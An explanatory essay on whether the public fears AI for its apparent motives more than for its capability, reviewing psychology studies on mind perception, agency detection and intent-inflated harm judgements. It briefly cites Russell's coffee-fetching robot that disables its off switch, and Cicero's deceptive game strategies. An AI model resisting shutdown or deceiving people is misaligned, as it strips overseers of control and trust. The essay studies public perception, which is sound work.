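# Does apparent intention alarm the public about AI more than capability does?

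## What the claim says and how it could be tested

People who work on artificial intelligence (AI) often complain that the public fears the wrong thing. They say people fear machines that seem to want something, like science-fiction robots that turn on their makers, and pay too little attention to machines that are merely powerful, which could do great harm by being very good at what they do. Because this is a claim about how people react, psychologists can test it by showing people different AI systems and comparing their reactions.

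The physicist Stephen Hawking gave the complaint its best-known wording in October 2015, when he answered questions from Reddit users. *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI* (Tegmark, 2015) reproduces the exchange. A teacher of AI courses described having "The Terminator Conversation" in every class, and telling students that software has no motives or evil morality and that the real danger is the unpredictable behaviour of complex code. Hawking agreed that the media often misrepresented the matter and replied, "The real risk with AI isn't malice but competence." He gave the example of an engineer in charge of a hydroelectric project who has nothing against ants but drowns them by flooding their anthill.

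Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, had already made a similar point in a comment on an essay by Jaron Lanier. He wrote that the primary concern was "not spooky emergent consciousness but simply the ability to make high-quality decisions" (quoted in AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell’s description of AI risk*). In Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (2016), he called Hollywood's theory of spontaneously evil machine consciousness "just silly". He wrote that the real problem was that AI might become incredibly good at achieving something other than what people really want.

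Hawking and Russell both ruled out malice, and Russell also ruled out consciousness, but neither ruled out goals. Hawking's dangerous machine is extremely good at accomplishing its goals. Russell's example is a robot whose only task is to fetch coffee. It has a strong incentive to disable its off switch because it cannot fetch coffee if someone turns it off. The popular complaint that the public fears AI having wants and overlooks its power therefore goes further than either of them did. Neither man offered data on what the public fears. Hawking blamed the media, Russell blamed Hollywood, and the teacher was reporting on a classroom.

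### Capability, goals and apparent intention

A self-driving car illustrates the difference between capability and goal-directedness. Its capability is what it can do and how well, regardless of what it is trying to do. This includes keeping to its lane, recognising a red light and stopping in time on a wet road. Goal-directedness means acting to bring about an outcome and adjusting when obstacles appear. The car is goal-directed if it heads for the address its passenger typed in and finds another way when a street is closed, even though it has no feelings or malice.

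Capability and goals can vary separately. Russell's example in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019) is that a car that becomes a better driver will not spontaneously start refusing to go to addresses divisible by 17.

Autonomy is a more ambiguous term. In engineering, it usually means acting without step-by-step human instruction, as when a car changes lanes by itself. Some psychologists also use it to mean choosing one's own goals, as if the car picked its own destination. Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026), in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, used this second sense when they told some participants about Corion, a fictional assistant that turned itself on when a cool breeze blew through the room, gave up its calculations and decided to read about wind and heat instead. Results about one kind of autonomy may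 not hold for the other.

Sentience is the capacity to sense and feel. The Future of Life Institute's *The Top Myths About Advanced AI* argues that sentience has no bearing on risk, because a driverless car that hits someone does the same harm whether or not it has experiences.

Perceived intention, unlike the other four, is a fact about the observer. It is the belief that a system acts on a motive of its own, whether or not it does. If the car forces a cyclist into the kerb, the cyclist may feel strongly that it did so on purpose, even if the cause was a dirty camera. Such beliefs can arise through agency detection, which is the tendency to infer that an agent lies behind an event or a movement, and through anthropomorphism, which is the attribution of human characteristics to something that is not human.

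Psychologists call it mind perception when people attribute mental capacities to another being or thing. They commonly divide it into perceived agency, which covers planning, self-control and acting, and perceived experience, which covers feelings such as pain, fear or pleasure.

Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025), in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, asked 975 US adults to rate AI systems, animals, people and objects from 0 to 100 on agency and experience. For agency, participants judged how capable each entity was of making plans, working towards goals and exercising self-control. The fourteen AI systems' average ratings ranged from 22 to 39 for agency, compared with 94 for an adult human, and from 5 to 17 for experience. A Tesla Full Self-Driving car was among the four AI systems rated highest for agency, roughly level with a chicken.

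These ratings do not separate motive from capability, because they cover both working towards a goal, which suggests a motive, and making good plans, which is a skill. The two programs rated highest on agency, Cicero and AlphaZero, are game players known for their strategy, and participants may have been responding to how well they play. If people who see more agency in AI also fear it more, that could be because it seems to want something or because it seems clever.

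### What counts as alarm

"Alarm" can refer to a feeling, a belief or a political preference. Worry is the feeling. Perceived threat is the belief that AI may harm people's safety, jobs or resources (realistic threat) or their sense of what makes humans distinctive (identity threat). Policy support is willingness to back limits on AI. Someone can believe that self-driving cars will put taxi drivers out of work without worrying about it. Someone else can be nervous about the cars but oppose a ban because they hope the cars will reduce road deaths.

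Pauketat and colleagues asked separately whether AI may harm people and whether advanced forms of it should be banned. Across their four experiments, the correlation between the two measures was between 0.45 and 0.58, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one, so each leaves most of the variation in the other unexplained. Three of the experiments compared an autonomous version of Corion with a non-autonomous one. The autonomous version raised perceived harm in all three but did not raise support for bans in any of them, so a finding about perceived threat cannot be treated as a finding about policy. Part of the reason may be that participants read about a single assistant and then answered questions about AI in general, and one odd assistant is weak grounds for a global ban.

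### Three versions of the claim

The complaint can mean at least three things, which need different evidence.

- Version A: apparent motive raises alarm.
- Version B: apparent motive raises alarm more than capability does.
- Version C: capability alarms people mainly when a motive seems present.

Why motive would have any such effect is a question for psychological theory, and whether people are wrong to attend to it is a separate question. A hypothetical experiment with four groups shows what each version of the claim implies. Two groups read about a self-driving car that can manage only dry motorways, and two read about one that drives better than any human on any road. Within each pair, one group also reads that the car has begun to take passengers where it prefers to go. Everyone then rates their alarm from 1 to 7. The averages below are invented, and other numbers with the same general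 pattern would also fit each version.

| | Low capability | High capability |
|---|---|---|
| No apparent motive | A: 3.0; B: 3.0; C: 3.0 | A: 4.0; B: 3.5; C: 3.0 |
| Apparent motive | A: 4.0; B: 4.5; C: 3.0 | A: 5.0; B: 5.0; C: 5.0 |

Version A is true if the bottom row is higher than the top row on average, whatever the effect of capability. In the numbers given here, motive and capability each add one point, so A is true and B is false. Under version B, motive adds a point and a half and capability adds half a point.

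Under version C, neither motive nor capability has any effect alone, but together they add two points, which statisticians call an interaction. Their average effects across the whole table are then equal, so C can be true while B is false. The same four numbers also fit a different description, that motive alarms people mainly when the system is powerful. The averages alone cannot show which description is closer to how people think.

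All three patterns have 3.0 in the top left cell and 5.0 in the bottom right. An experiment that compares a modest tool with a powerful, scheming machine fills in only those two cells, so its result would fit all three equally well. The patterns differ in the other two cells, which cover a powerful system with no apparent motive and a weak one that seems to have a motive.

*The Myth Of AI* (Lanier, 2014), the essay on which Russell was commenting, describes a reaction that would contradict all three versions. Lanier imagines disaffected teenagers or terrorists sending out cheap, 3D-printed assassination drones, and then a self-directed AI doing the same. He argues that it makes no difference which of them does it, and that even a random process could cause the same trouble, because the problem is the device that can kill. A public that reacted this way would produce 3.0 and 5.0 in both the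 top and bottom rows.

Very few experiments vary motive and capability together. Pauketat and colleagues varied two traits together in two experiments, with 741 and 1,451 US adults, but the traits were autonomy and sentience. The AI, called Corion, had the same job in every version: doing calculations, solving problems, and searching for and summarising information.

In another of their experiments, participants who read that Corion could feel, and read nothing about its independence, still rated it about 37 points out of 100 more autonomous than did participants who read that it could not feel. People fill in what a description leaves out, which would be a difficulty for any study of motive and capability. Some readers who learn that a car outdrives every human will probably suppose that it has plans of its own, and the condition meant to present high capability without motive will then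 suggest a good deal of motive to them. Researchers can at least check for this by asking participants afterwards how capable and how purposeful the car seemed.

### Why version B is hard to test

Even if the imaginary experiment came out as version B implies, a sceptic could reply that the researchers had compared a large change in motive with a small change in capability, such as a car that ignores its passengers' wishes with one that brakes slightly sooner. The result might well reverse if they instead compared a mild preference for scenic routes with the ability to drive any vehicle on Earth. Motive and capability have no common unit, so "more" has no clear meaning until someone shows that the changes are comparable in size.

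The usual measures of effect size do not remove the problem, though they are needed for reading the evidence. Suppose that 200 people rate the danger of self-driving cars from 1 to 7. The 100 who read about a car with an apparent motive give an average of 4.5, and the 100 who read about a car without one give 4.0. In both groups the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual ratings spread around the average, is 1.5. Cohen's d is the difference between the averages in units of the standard deviation:

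d = (4.5 − 4.0) / 1.5 = 0.33

By a common convention, 0.5 counts as a medium effect and 0.8 as a large one.

The share of variance measures how much of the variation in the ratings is associated with the description people read. Each group's average lies 0.25 from the overall average of 4.25, so the difference between the groups contributes a variance of 0.25² = 0.0625. Differences among people who read the same description contribute 1.5² = 2.25. The description therefore accounts for 0.0625 / 2.3125, or 2.7 per cent, of the total variance.

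In the first Corion experiment, describing the assistant as autonomous changed what people believed about Corion far more than how dangerous they thought AI was. The description raised ratings of Corion's autonomy from 12 to 75 out of 100 (d = 3.20), but raised the perceived harm of AI by about half a point on a seven-point scale (d = 0.28). In the fourth and largest experiment, autonomy accounted for 0.3 per cent of the variance in perceived harm. Part of the gap between the two effects is unsurprising, since participants already had opinions about AI that a page on a fictional assistant was unlikely to overturn.

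Cohen's d puts the reactions on a common scale, but not their causes. Pauketat and colleagues came unusually close to matching the causes as well. Their description of autonomy changed ratings of autonomy by 63 points, and their description of sentience changed ratings of sentience by the same amount. However, a 63-point change in rated autonomy is not necessarily equivalent to a 63-point change in rated sentience.

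Whether sentience or autonomy mattered more also depended on the outcome. Sentience had the larger average effect across all seven outcomes, which included how much mind people saw in Corion and how well they thought AI should be treated (d = 0.90, compared with 0.70 for autonomy). Autonomy affected perceived harm more reliably. It did so in every experiment that varied it, while sentience affected perceived harm in the second experiment but not in the two that followed.

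A fairer test of version B would use several levels of motive and several of capability, and have independent judges rate the size of each step. Alternatively, the test could take both ranges from AI systems that people can already use. "More" would then mean "more across that year's systems", and the answer could change with the next generation of products.

Versions A and C are easier to test. To test A, researchers only need to find the direction of one effect. To test C, they compare the effect of the same improvement in capability with and without an apparent motive, so they don't need a common scale for motive and capability.

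## Psychological theories that link apparent motive to fear

An apparent motive can frighten people only if they see it and take it as a sign of danger. Most of the theories in this debate explain only why people see a motive. They can explain why a passenger thinks a self-driving car has intentions, but that passenger might still feel safe.

### How people come to see motives

In *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, Heider and Simmel (1944) showed undergraduate women a film of about two and a half minutes. A large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around a rectangle with a side that opens like a door. The large triangle hits the small one, chases the disc and finally breaks the rectangle's walls.

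Heider and Simmel asked the first group of 34 women to write down what happened. Only one described it almost entirely in geometric terms. The other 33 described living beings, usually people, and 19 of them told a connected story, such as two men fighting over a woman.

A second group of 36 women, told to treat the shapes as people, described what kind of person the large triangle was. Thirty-five used words such as "aggressive", "mean" or "bully", while five used words such as "strong" or "forceful". These answers give at most limited support to version B. The large triangle plainly won the fight, and the women still remarked on its character far more than on its strength, but the question invited them to describe character. Some of the answers that Heider and Simmel counted as aggressive, such as "taking advantage of his size", also refer to strength. The women did not say whether the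 triangle frightened them.

The 44 people in the third group saw the film backwards. The triangle was as large as before, but in the three of their stories that Heider and Simmel print, it is variously a man trying to rescue a woman, a prisoner who escapes, and a father who hardly fights back. The triangle's movement, more than its size, seems to have made it a villain when the film ran forwards.

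In *Belief as explanation*, Willard and Russell-Wilks (2025) warn against taking Heider and Simmel's film as evidence that people see minds where they have no reason to. Heider and Simmel designed the shapes to move as living things do, and later researchers found that viewers stop seeing agents when some of these movement cues are missing. The women who watched the film also did not believe that the triangle was alive. In Willard and Russell-Wilks's view, they were describing the story they thought the film-makers wanted to tell.

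People may also have a practical reason for describing a machine as if it had motives. *Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) describes three ways a chess player could try to predict a computer opponent's next move. A player taking the physical stance would trace the flow of energy through the circuits, which would work in principle but take a hopeless amount of labour. A player taking the design stance would follow the program's instructions and assume that nothing breaks down. A player taking the intentional stance would assume that the computer has the goal of winning and knows where the pieces are, and then work out its best move.

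Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, described the intentional stance as a procedure. One treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purpose, and predicts that it will act to get what it wants. He applied this to thermostats, and recalled an electrician who told him that lightning "always wants to find the best way to ground". The electrician was explaining how to protect a water pump, and presumably did not think that the lightning was hostile to it.

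People can talk about what a machine wants without believing that it has a motive of its own. In 1971 Dennett left open whether chess computers really have desires. By 1981 he was arguing that if attributing beliefs and desires to something predicts its behaviour reliably and in detail, it is a believer in the fullest sense. Neither position implies that people will fear such a machine.

The intentional stance suggests that greater capability could alarm people partly by making a machine seem to have a motive. Dennett noted that the best chess computers of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to predict from the program, and that the only method that worked was to treat them as rational opponents. If that holds for other machines, a self-driving car that learns to handle heavier traffic will also become harder to describe without saying that it wants to overtake. The stance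 also combines a goal with the skill to reach it. This combination is closer to version C than to version B, because a chess computer that seems to want to win is a threat only if it plays well.

### Two dimensions of mind

The division of mind perception into agency and experience comes from a large online study. Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007), in *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, asked people to compare 13 characters, including a baby, a dog, a frog, a dead woman, God and a sociable robot called Kismet. In each survey, respondents compared all 78 possible pairs on a single question, such as which character was more capable of feeling pain. The 2,040 respondents completed 2,399 surveys, which covered 18 mental capacities and six personal judgements, such as which character they liked more.

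Gray and colleagues then used factor analysis, a method that finds groups of ratings that rise and fall together. Eleven capacities, including hunger, fear, pain and joy, formed a group they named experience, which accounted for 88 per cent of the variance. The other seven, including self-control, memory, planning and thought, formed agency, which accounted for 8 per cent. Ladak and colleagues report that the robot's agency fell between that of a young chimpanzee and a five-year-old child, and its experience was about that of a dead person.

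Agency and experience mattered for different moral judgements. When respondents imagined that both characters had caused a person's death, they usually thought the one with more agency deserved more punishment (a correlation of 0.82, compared with 0.22 for experience). When they imagined having to harm one of the characters, they were usually more reluctant to harm the one with more capacity for experience (0.85, compared with 0.26 for agency). These correlations rest on only 13 characters, but they suggest that people will blame a machine more if it seems able to plan. Blame could increase alarm, since people tend to overestimate a harm they think was deliberate, but Gray and colleagues did not ask which characters were frightening. Their account is compatible with version A and has no bearing on B or C, because agency mixes motive with capability.

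It is unclear whether wanting something belongs to agency. A factor loading measures how closely a capacity goes with a dimension, up to a maximum of 1. *Supporting Online Material for Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007) gives planning a loading of 0.82 on agency and 0.55 on experience. Desire, which the survey explained as longing or hoping for things, has loadings of 0.64 on agency and 0.76 on experience. One person may therefore see an AI that "wants" something as a planner, while another sees it as a creature with feelings.

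Weisman and colleagues, in *Rethinking people’s conceptions of mental life* (2017), noted that the distinction between agency and experience had come to define the field within a decade. They proposed three dimensions instead: body, heart and mind. Most measurements of how people see AI still use agency and experience.

Banks and Li (2026), in *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability*, recruited people at fairs, shopping venues, campus centres and a museum, and asked about the mental capacities of AI in general. Average scores were 4.24 out of 7 for agency and 2.31 for experience. On a scale from 0 to 100, these are about 54 and 22, both higher than for any of the fourteen AI systems in the study by Ladak and colleagues. The samples and products differed, but the questions may also explain some of the gap. Ladak and colleagues asked only about plans, goals and self-control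 to measure agency, whereas the approach Banks and Li used also covers remembering and communicating, which people can see computers doing.

Ladak and colleagues also asked how wrong it would be for each system to harm a person, and how far it would deserve to be held morally responsible for a bad outcome. They averaged the two answers into a moral agency score. The Tesla Full Self-Driving car scored highest of the AI systems, at 55 out of 100, about the same as a chimpanzee. Cicero, the game-playing system that had scored highest on planning and self-control, scored clearly lower, even though its description mentioned that it used "deceptive strategies". Perhaps people were thinking that a car can kill someone and a program that plays a board game cannot. If so, they were responding to what a system could do as well as to how scheming it seemed. Across the AI systems, perceived experience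 predicted moral agency about as well as perceived agency did, so the 2007 division between the two does not carry over to current machines.

### Agency detection as an evolved alarm

The study of religion offers a more direct link between apparent motive and fear. In *Faces in the Clouds*, the anthropologist Stewart Guthrie (1993) sought to explain why people see human or living things everywhere, from faces in clouds to gods in the weather. He argued that perception is a bet made under uncertainty, and that the best policy is to bet on whatever would matter most if it were there. For a hiker, mistaking a boulder for a bear is better than the reverse. The psychologist Justin Barrett later proposed that people evolved a special mechanism for this, which he called the hyperactive agency detection device.

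A little arithmetic shows how the bet works. Let p be the probability that the shape ahead is a bear, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss. Taking fright is the better policy when the expected cost of ignoring the shape is greater than the expected cost of reacting to it:

p × M > (1 − p) × F, which is the same as p > F / (F + M)

If missing a bear is 100 times as bad as making a needless detour, the hiker should react to any shape with more than a 1/101 (about 1 per cent) chance of being a bear, even though nearly all the alarms at that threshold will be false.

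In this theory, M depends on what the agent could do. If the shape might be a hedgehog, and missing a hedgehog is no worse than making a needless detour, the threshold rises to 50 per cent. Followed strictly, the argument predicts that people will be quickest to see agents where an agent would be dangerous. That makes the theory closer to version C, since the alarm depends on both the presence of an agent and its power to do harm. People often read it as version A, in which any hint of an agent causes alarm.

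In *Revisiting Feeling of Threat and Agency Detection*, Szymanek, Nenadalová and Van Leeuwen (2024) tested a related prediction of the theory, that people will make more false detections when they expect hostile beings than when they expect neutral ones, because missing a hostile being should do more harm. Their 199 participants wore virtual-reality headsets and spent five minutes walking through a dark, foggy forest, pressing a button whenever they thought they had detected a being. The forest contained none. One group had heard that the beings were hostile and the other that they were neutral, and both groups expected the same number.

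The hostile description made people more anxious, but it did not produce a statistically significant increase in false detections. Participants who expected hostile beings pressed the button 4.89 times on average, compared with 3.08 for the others. Individuals varied so much that a gap of this size could be due to chance (p = 0.060, above the usual threshold of 0.05). A further test did not show that the true difference was negligible, so the study neither supports nor refutes the theory. More anxious participants reported more beings (a correlation of 0.24), but they rated their anxiety after the walk, so thinking that they had met something in the fog may have made them anxious.

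In some earlier experiments, people who felt threatened detected more agents, but in a series of five studies they did not. The threat in these experiments was unrelated to the agents people were looking for. A rival theory holds that people see agents who are not there when they expect many agents and cannot trust their senses, without any special alarm being involved. In an earlier experiment in a virtual forest, people who expected more beings reported more of them.

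Willard and Russell-Wilks go further and argue that, in almost 30 years, nobody has produced convincing evidence that people are biased towards detecting too many agents. They think people are, if anything, reluctant to detect agents when evidence is ambiguous. People do see faces in clouds and toast, but the brain corrects the mistake in about a quarter of a second. In *The Psychology of Robots and Artificial Intelligence*, Gray, Yam and colleagues doubt that the brain contains a dedicated device for detecting agents, but they accept that people are hypersensitive to them.

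Even a well-supported theory of agency detection would not fit AI well. The hiker doesn't know whether anything is there, while someone using a chatbot knows that it is there and may wonder whether it has purposes. Willard and Russell-Wilks make a similar objection about gods, since believers do not usually expect to find a god physically hiding nearby. They propose that people explain important events by appealing to minds when they have no simpler explanation, and that doing so takes effort. People once explained droughts by the moods of gods and did so less as they learned how weather works. If the same is true of AI, people should see fewer motives in a system once they have a good mechanical explanation of what it did.

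### Three conditions for anthropomorphism

Willard and Russell-Wilks draw here on a 2007 paper by Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo. *On Seeing Human* examines why people anthropomorphise some things and not others, and why some people do it more. It identifies one condition concerning knowledge and two concerning needs.

People know other people best, and they use this knowledge whenever something reminds them of a human. Epley and colleagues called this elicited agent knowledge. A self-driving car with a voice and a name will elicit more of it than one with a row of warning lights. People also need to understand and predict what is around them, a need Epley and colleagues called effectance motivation. A passenger whose car keeps braking on an empty road may conclude that the car is nervous, because that would explain the braking. Finally, people need company (sociality motivation),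 so a lonely commuter is more likely than a sociable one to treat the car as a companion.

These conditions explain when people will see a human-like motive, but seeing one would only sometimes cause fear. The lonely commuter is looking for a friend. The passenger who decides that the car is nervous may even feel calmer, having found a way to predict it. *Uncanny Valley in Conversation* (Jang, Lee and Song, 2026) cites earlier research showing that people trust vehicles more when these have human-like features, and that human-like agents keep their users' trust better after making mistakes. These findings are evidence against the simplest form of version A, in which any apparent motive raises alarm. Alarm must also depend on what the motive appears to be.

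The need to predict also means that fear can lead people to see motives. Someone who already finds a system alarming has a strong reason to work out what it will do next, and may explain its behavior by attributing a motive to it. If a survey finds that frightened people see more intention in AI, that perception could therefore be a result of their fear rather than its cause.

### Machines that seem to feel

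People may also find a machine unsettling because it seems to feel. The "uncanny valley" is the idea that robots become more likeable as they look more human, until they look almost human and suddenly seem creepy. Gray and Wegner (2012), in *Feeling robots and human zombies*, proposed that this happens because a human-like face suggests a mind, and in particular the capacity for experience.

In an experiment that involved no face, 45 people read about a supercomputer called the Delta-Cray and rated how uneasy, unnerved and creeped out they felt, from 1 to 5. One group read that it was like a normal computer but much more powerful, and their average rating was 1.22. A second group read that it could plan ahead, control itself and carry out actions independently, and their average was 1.36, which was not significantly different. A third group read that it could feel hunger, fear and other emotions,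 and their average was 3.27.

This experiment comes close to comparing capability with motive, and neither had much effect. Participants scored almost at the bottom of the scale both for a much more powerful computer and for one that could plan and act for itself. However, each group had only about 15 members, and the descriptions gave the planning computer no particular aim, whereas the feeling computer could be hungry and so want something. Participants might have reacted differently to a computer that was planning to get something.

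Gray and Wegner attributed the unease to broken expectations, because people expect machines to act but not to feel. In another of their experiments, 44 people read about a man, and those who read that he could not feel pain, pleasure or fear found him more unsettling (2.88) than those who read that he was normal (1.88) or that he could not make plans (1.98). The description made him strange but gave no reason to think him powerful or hostile, so the explanation predicts none of the three versions. It concerns eeriness, which may have little to do with believing that something is dangerous. In the Corion experiments, autonomy raised perceived harm more reliably than sentience did, almost the reverse of what Gray and Wegner found for unease.

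Later research only partly supports the explanation. According to Jang and colleagues, people found robots eerier when they were described as able to feel than when they were described as able to plan and act, and least eerie when they were described as mere tools. But a statistical analysis of many such studies found that a robot's appearance often mattered more than what people read about its feelings, and that the descriptions made hardly any difference when people could also see the robot. An AI that professes feelings can also attract people. In Jang and colleagues' own experiment, 193 university students each had a short scripted session with an AI counsellor that talked about its own experiences to varying degrees. When the counsellor looked like a machine, students felt closest to it if it revealed a little about itself, and less close if it revealed deep emotions. When it looked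 human, their evaluations generally rose as it revealed more.

### Warmth and competence

The theory that deals most directly with both motive and capability began as an account of how people judge each other. Susan Fiske, Amy Cuddy and Peter Glick summarised it in their 2007 review, *Universal dimensions of social cognition*. When people meet a stranger, they want to know whether the stranger means them well or ill, and whether the stranger can act on that intention. Fiske and colleagues called these dimensions warmth, which includes friendliness and trustworthiness, and competence, which includes skill and intelligence.

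People judge warmth before competence. Fiske and colleagues argued that this makes evolutionary sense, because a stranger's ability matters little until one knows how the stranger intends to use it. Warmth largely determines whether an impression is good or bad, and competence then determines how good or bad it is, because skill makes a friend more useful and an enemy more dangerous.

It is tempting to read this as version B, since intent comes first. But the order in which people judge two things does not determine how much each one matters. Someone may check whether a gun is pointing at them before wondering whether it is loaded, and would be wrong to conclude that the bullets are less important. Fiske and colleagues did not express their theory as an equation, but the simplest one that fits it multiplies the two judgements:

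alarm = 1 + ill intent × capability

Suppose that one experiment doubles the ill intent that people see in a self-driving car, from 1 to 2, and triples its capability, from 1 to 3. Another experiment triples the ill intent and only doubles the capability. The equation then gives these ratings on a scale from 1 to 7:

| | Low capability | High capability |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, less ill intent | 2 | 4 |
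| First experiment, more ill intent | 3 | 7 |
| Second experiment, less ill intent | 2 | 3 |
| Second experiment, more ill intent | 4 | 7 |

In the first experiment, ill intent adds 2 points on average and capability adds 3, so version B is false. In the second, ill intent adds 3 and capability adds 2, so version B is true, even though people's psychology has not changed. Both experiments show the pattern of version C, in which higher capability adds more when people see more ill intent. It adds 4 points rather than 2 in the first experiment, and 3 rather than 1 in the second. If people saw no ill intent, capability would add nothing.

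The theory is hard to apply to AI. Fiske and colleagues developed it largely by asking about social groups, and found that people typically envied groups that seemed competent but cold, such as the rich. People may not feel the same way about a machine, and even if they did, their envy might not turn into fear.

A low score for warmth can mean indifference as well as malice. Under the theory, Hawking's engineer, who floods the anthill without a thought for the ants, would count as cold and highly competent, and would alarm anyone in the ants' position who understood the project. Fiske and colleagues found that people tend to see a group as cold when it seems to compete with them for resources. An AI that takes people's jobs might seem cold for the same reason, even to someone who is sure that it wants nothing. That person could become more alarmed as the AI improved, and a researcher who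 had asked only about motives would mistakenly attribute the alarm to capability alone.

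## Judgements of harm: deliberate, accidental and caused by machines

Susan Fiske, who helped develop the warmth and competence model, has also studied whether a motive changes how much damage people perceive. Ames and Fiske (2013) tested this in *Intentional Harms Are Worse, Even When They're Not* by describing equal losses with different causes. If a loss looks larger when someone meant to cause it, an apparent motive could make a machine seem more dangerous even to people who think they are judging only what it did.

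### The pay cut and the river

In one experiment, 80 people read about the head of a profit-sharing company whose poor investment cost his employees part of their pay. Some read that he had made a mistake, and others that he had invested badly on purpose so that the employees would work harder for future profits. The employees lost the same amount either way. According to Scientific American's *A "Blame Bias" Distorts Our Judgment* (2013), people who thought the loss was deliberate rated the harm 39 per cent higher on a scale from 0 to 100.

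The participants were not necessarily wrong to rate deliberate harm as worse. An employee whose boss cuts her pay on purpose loses trust as well as money, and she may reasonably expect him to do it again. Ames and Fiske therefore also asked for estimates in dollars, which are less likely to include these other harms.

In that experiment, 55 people read about a town with a water shortage. They then saw the resulting losses, such as $80 for medical supplies and $600 for crops, appear in quick succession on a screen, and estimated the total. The actual total was $2,862. People who had read that a man deliberately diverted the river estimated $5,120 on average, while the others estimated $2,753.

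Accounts differ on what the others had read. Scientific American describes a man who diverted the river by accident. The Association for Psychological Science's *Intent to Harm*, a press release from the journal's publisher, describes a natural drought, and so does a post on a psychology blog, *Making the Bad Seem Worse* (2013). If it was a drought, the experiment compared harm caused by a person with harm caused by nature, and some of the gap may come from having a person to blame, whatever he intended. The pay-cut experiment does not have this problem, because the same man caused the loss in both versions.

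The dollar estimates also partly solve the problem with version B, that motive and capability have no common unit, because here the effects of motive and of the size of the loss can both be measured in dollars. Suppose people kept judging droughts as accurately as they did in the experiment. A drought would then have to cause about $5,320 of damage (5,120 / 2,753 × 2,862) before people put it at $5,120. The culprit therefore raised the average estimate as much as an 86 per cent increase in real damage would have done. Tripling the drought's damage would have raised the estimate more than the culprit did, so whether motive or the size of the loss matters more still depends on how much each one varies.

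The size of a loss is only a rough stand-in for capability, however. A burst pipe can do more damage than a skilled burglar.

Ames and Fiske checked two simpler explanations. People might have been careless, so the researchers offered money for accurate answers, but the overestimate persisted. People might also have added something to the total as a punishment, so the researchers provided separate spaces for the sum of the losses and for punitive damages, but people still overestimated the sum. Neither check shows that the bias would persist if people could read the figures carefully. The figures went by quickly, and someone who could add them up on paper would presumably get much closer to $2,862, whatever they thought of the culprit.

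### Wanting to blame

Ames and Fiske argue that people who want to punish someone exaggerate the harm as part of building a case against him. To test this, they asked participants in some of the studies how much they wanted to blame, condemn and punish the person responsible. If intent inflates the harm only by making people want to blame, two people who want to blame equally should see equal harm, even if one thinks it was deliberate and the other thinks it was an accident. Statisticians call this full mediation, and Ames and Fiske reported that their data fitted it. As *Making the Bad Seem Worse* points out, they could not run this analysis on the river experiment, because nobody is responsible for a lack of rain.

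However, mediation analysis cannot establish whether the desire to blame comes before the perception of greater harm. Seeing more harm may instead make people want to blame more, and the statistics could look much the same.

Ames and Fiske (2015), in *Perceived intent motivates people to magnify observed harms*, tried to measure the motive to blame more directly. Earlier researchers had usually inferred it from how blameworthy people thought someone was, but people can think someone deserves blame without feeling any urge to blame him. Ames and Fiske borrowed methods from animal research, where scientists judge how much an animal wants something by whether it chooses it and how hard it works for it. Participants who had read about a deliberate harm were more likely than those who had read about an unintended one to choose blaming, condemning and punishing over other appealing tasks. Another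 experiment measured how much effort people put into blaming, how fast they did it and for how long. These results make the case-building account more believable, but they show that intent creates a desire to blame, not that this desire inflates estimates of harm.

Researchers have since found related effects in other settings, without repeating the river experiment. In *The impact of legal expertise on moral decision-making biases*, judges, attorneys and people without legal training rated the severity of harms from 1 to 9. All three groups rated deliberate harms as more severe than accidental ones, although the researchers had matched the range of the two. Intent accounted for about half of the variance not explained by other factors.

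This gap was wider among judges and attorneys than among people without legal training. The two groups rated deliberate harms about the same, but the legal experts rated accidental harms as less severe, perhaps because their work has taught them to excuse accidents. In the river experiment, by contrast, people were accurate about the drought and exaggerated the deliberate loss. We cannot tell from these ratings which group was biased, because a rating from 1 to 9, unlike a sum of money, has no correct answer.

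In *The Aversive Racism Theory of Cultural Appropriation*, Black and White participants judged how much harm an act of cultural appropriation did. The average rating was 2.99 when they had no information about the person's intent, 4.49 when they learned that it was bad and 2.32 when they learned that it was good. A motive can therefore reduce the harm that people see as well as increase it. If the same is true of machines, a self-driving car that seems to care about cyclists could look less harmful than one that seems to have no motive. That possibility is a further problem for the simplest form of version A.

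### Gilbert's argument about climate change

If people exaggerate deliberate harms, they may neglect dangers that nobody intends. Ames and Fiske suggested that policymakers spend too much on preventing murders and terrorist attacks, compared with global warming and malnutrition, partly because intent makes harms look bigger.

The psychologist Daniel Gilbert made a broader version of this argument seven years earlier, in *It's The End Of The World As We Know It* (2006). An editor at the Los Angeles Times had asked him why people were not panicking about global warming if it was so dangerous. Gilbert answered that human brains evolved to respond to threats with four features, all of which terrorism has and global warming lacks.

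The first of Gilbert's four features of an alarming threat is a human agent. People are social animals who think constantly about what others want and plan, so an intentional act holds their attention more than an accident does. "Global warming isn't trying to kill us, and that's a shame," Gilbert wrote. He thought stopping it would be the nation's top priority if a brutal dictator had inflicted it. The second feature is that the threat offends people's moral sense. Societies have moral rules about food and sex but none about atmospheric chemistry. The third is that the threat is immediate, and the fourth is that it arrives suddenly enough to notice. Gilbert suggested that the people of Los Angeles would have shut down the city if its traffic had grown in one day as much as it had over several decades.

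Gilbert's newspaper essay did not report any experiment. His main evidence for the role of intention was that people worried more about anthrax, which killed almost nobody, than about influenza, which killed 250,000 to 500,000 people a year. But influenza is also more familiar than anthrax, and most people who catch it have recovered from it before, so the comparison cannot show which difference matters. Comparing terrorism with global warming has the same problem, because by Gilbert's own account they differ in four ways.

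The complaint about AI and the public resembles Gilbert's first reason, but his other reasons could explain the same observation. If people do pay little attention to an AI that becomes more capable but seems to want nothing, that may be because it has no motive, because it improves gradually, or because they expect the damage to come later. A study would have to hold the other features constant to test whether the lack of motive is the reason.

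### Hazards without a villain

Michael Siegrist and Bernadette Sütterlin, in *Human and Nature-Caused Hazards* (2014), found in a series of experiments that people judged the same outcome, such as a number of birds killed by oil, more negatively when humans had caused it than when nature had.

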